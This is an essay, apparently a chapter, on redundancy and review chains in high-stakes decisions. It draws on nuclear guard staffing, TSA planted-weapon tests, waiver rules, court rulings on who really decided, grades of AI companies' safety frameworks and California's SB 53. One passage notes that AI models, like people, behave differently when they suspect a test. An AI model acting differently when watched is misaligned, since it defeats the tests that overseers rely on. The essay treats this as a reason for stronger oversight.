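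After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists, the existing guards might relax, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines, which assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, which is far too high but keeps the arithmetic simple, and the aircraft can fly on one engine. The chance of a crash is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. The third engine increases the risk of a failure that destroys all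 the engines by more than it reduces the risk of all of them failing separately.

A reviewer who rewrites what goes up to the next stage can damage the chain in this way, as when the recommendation against launching Bard disappeared from the assessment. A reviewer who can only say no doesn't pose this risk. Adding a stage is therefore safer if the new reviewer passes on the original documents along with her own comments.

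Sagan's argument depends on how much people relax when others share the job. He assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had data to support this figure, and tried others. The table applies three of these assumptions to reviewers who would each catch 75% of flaws alone and whose misses are otherwise independent.

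| Reviewers | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone's catch rate | Each addition cuts it by 15% | Each addition cuts it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third reviewer does slight harm, and six reviewers catch nothing. Bunn thought this collapse implausible because many sites keep large guard forces, and their managers evidently find the guards useful. With a 5% cut, extra reviewers keep helping. Bunn concluded that Sagan had given a good reason to study the question but had not shown that adding guards was a mistake. He suggested collecting data from mock attacks.

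Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turns Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. In it, infiltration by hostile guards made security worse, and relaxing led to wasted effort. Overconfidence did no damage by itself but left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation shows that two of Sagan's mechanisms can work as he described, but it can't show how strong they are at a real site.

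Sagan also offered a third explanation for the Challenger launch, besides schedule pressure and the normalisation of deviance. He argued that the managers took a greater risk because they trusted the backup O-ring. All four senior managers at Thiokol dropped their support for a delay after a Marshall official reminded them of it. That backup was mostly nominal, since NASA had formally stopped counting on it three years earlier. Sagan's explanation accounts well for one argument made that night, but not for the whole decision, because the engineers who opposed the launch also knew about the second ring.

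### Planting flaws to see who catches them

An organisation can test how much its reviewers relax by giving them items they should reject. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and records how often its airport screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories in the US must analyse test samples alongside their patients' samples without knowing the correct results, and face sanctions if they don't take part.

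Pistillo and colleagues cite both as precedents for AI companies. They propose testing the people who approve the most serious decisions, such as large training runs and releases, by giving them flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many they override. A low score would suggest people are approving the agents' work without examining it.

Besides scoring how many planted flaws an executive catches, the company has to count how many sound proposals she rejects, because she could catch every flaw by rejecting everything.

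Serious decisions are also rare, which makes approvers hard to test. An approver who misses 45% of bad proposals would still catch all five planted in a test about once in twenty attempts, so a perfect score on five proves little. A perfect score on twenty would make a miss rate above 14% unlikely, but a company that makes a dozen major release decisions a year can't hide twenty false ones among them. It could test lower-level reviewers more often, since they handle more cases, and test executives on past decisions with the outcomes removed. It would also have to make sure that nobody carried out a planted proposal that was approved.

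#### What the tests overstate

Seeded-flaw tests probably make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Bunn makes the same point about mock attacks on American nuclear sites, where the guards know when an exercise is under way. He expected this to hide the kind of slackening that worried Sagan. Similarly, a laboratory that recognises a test sample can give it to its best technician.

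Planted flaws also test only for problems that somebody has thought of. A screener who spots every fictitious pistol may still miss a weapon of an unfamiliar design, and a release committee that catches a forged test score may not notice that nobody tested for sycophancy. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it, since reviewers who miss obvious planted errors while half-expecting a test will almost certainly miss real ones.

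The tests may still improve the reviews they measure. Real weapons are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one, and the fake ones in the tests give her a reason to keep looking.

#### Tests that nobody acted on

The TSA's experience also shows how an organisation can waste such tests. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some airports had failed to submit their screeners' results between 2009 and 2014. GAO blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. TSA officials told GAO that they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. In a separate programme, people posing as passengers tried to get prohibited items past the screeners, and the TSA itself judged the pass rates unreliable (GAO).

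By 2019 the TSA had improved these covert tests but was still slow to act on the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that a new process for fixing weaknesses had not fully worked. At a U.S. House hearing that year, a member of Congress complained that the tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that the agency had formally resolved none by September 2018. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, accepted GAO's recommendation to set deadlines and revised the process's charter to include them for key steps, such as assigning someone to lead the work on a vulnerability. An AI company that starts planting flaws should decide beforehand who receives the results and what happens after a bad one.

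### Who may grant a waiver

Testing the normal route doesn't help with cases that leave it. Two US government rules on AI allow exceptions but control them differently.

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. These are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but not the legal review.

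Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing before use and human oversight, for "high-impact" AI outside national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

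The Pentagon's rule is stricter about who can grant a waiver. The deputy secretary is the department's second most senior official and is unlikely to be running the project that needs one. A chief AI officer is closer to the work and is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so the same person may want a system in use and decide which safeguards to waive for it.

The budget office's rule produces better records. A written reason specific to one system can be checked later, and a central list lets an auditor see whether the same system keeps getting exceptions. Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row, and a list that his superiors had to read might have made the pattern hard to ignore. An organisation could combine the two approaches by having a senior person outside the project grant each waiver, recording the reason and setting an end date.

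### Laws about who really decided

A signature usually shows who is formally responsible, even if someone else effectively made the decision. In two rulings, courts have considered more than the signature.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person refused a loan wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, but SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency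 could deny having decided anything.

Under this ruling, a company's habits matter more than its organisation chart. If loan officers almost always follow the score, their signatures don't make the decision a human one. A court could examine how often they depart from the score, much as a regulator could examine how fast Cigna's doctors signed denials. Cases will be harder to judge when people have good reasons to follow a score most of the time.

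In the American case, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, people did the screening. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose supervisors resented his military duties. One of them accused him of breaking a workplace rule, and a human resources executive who did not share their hostility fired him after reading his personnel file. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that an employer can be liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the employee fired, and helps cause the firing. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

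The hospital argued that the executive's own review should protect it. The court held that a review isn't enough by itself, because the reviewer may rely on the supervisor's biased account. A review does protect the employer if it finds reasons for the firing unrelated to that account. This gives employers an incentive to look for independent evidence rather than just add another signature. But the ruling covers deliberate harm, and most faulty summaries in approval chains come from haste, optimism or honest misunderstanding.

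#### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

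Requiring the two people to check separately addresses the right problem, but the Sydney hospital's policy also required separate checks, and nurses did them 1% of the time. Both people will also be looking at the same match. Software that searches millions of faces will tend to find someone who looks very similar, and a resemblance that fools one trained person may well fool another. They would do better if one compared the faces and the other checked something else, such as where the matched person had been that day.

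Under the original Act, this rule was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Grading the AI companies' rules

AI companies mostly write their own rules about who reviews a model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

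| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median score for risk governance | 20% |
| Governance score if one company adopted the best practice found anywhere | 75% |
| Median score for having an executive in charge of risk | 0% |
| Anthropic's score for having such an executive | 75% |
| Companies that scored zero on internal audit | 7 of 12 |

Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks that people follow the rules. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. If a framework doesn't specify who should approve a release, an outsider can't tell whether the wrong person approved it.

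The gap between 20% and 75% is probably their most useful finding. A company may be right to claim that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model, but it can't claim that nobody knows how to name a risk officer or set up an internal audit. Other industries have done both for decades, and at least one AI company already does each of the things that make up the 75%.

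The low scores are harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues work at or with SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, and they took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of them. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, that they graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. The grades are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI published a second framework in May.

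Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of a low miss rate. Boeing had a formal unit of reviewers, a regulator supervising that unit and a detailed rulebook when it certified the 737 MAX. Grading a framework can show that a company has assigned nobody to challenge a decision, but finding out whether an assigned challenger opens the file requires access to the company.

### Who verifies under California's SB 53

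California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish such frameworks and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and twelve co-writers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach and discusses how to carry it out. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that rigid rules written now could quickly become outdated, but that waiting could expose people to serious harm.

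Their argument for delegating to the people with the knowledge is close to the FAA's argument for relying on Boeing's engineers, so it has the same weakness. The verifier may know only what the company chooses to disclose. The report accepts that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state has to make. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

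The state has started to add to the law. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its Government Operations Agency recommended in November that companies be required to report how much of their AI research is done by agents.

Verifiers will need a right of access, not just an invitation. Pistillo and colleagues consider METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic the most extensive independent one so far. The assessment was originally going to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that task was dropped partway through. There may have been a good reason, but a voluntary assessor has little power to insist on completing such a check.

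Independent verifiers may also be hard to find. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Both had finished their work on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests that their plans affected it. But if the same small group of experts moves between the companies and the organisations that check them, a verifier may be reviewing a future employer. California could require verifiers to wait before joining these companies, though this would make verifiers harder to recruit.

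A verifier with proper access could start with a random sample of past releases, compare the raw test results for each with the summary the decider received, and note what was left out. Sampling at random would let her check without first suspecting a problem. Toner and Murati each uncovered a false assurance at OpenAI by going to the original source, but they had to suspect something first.
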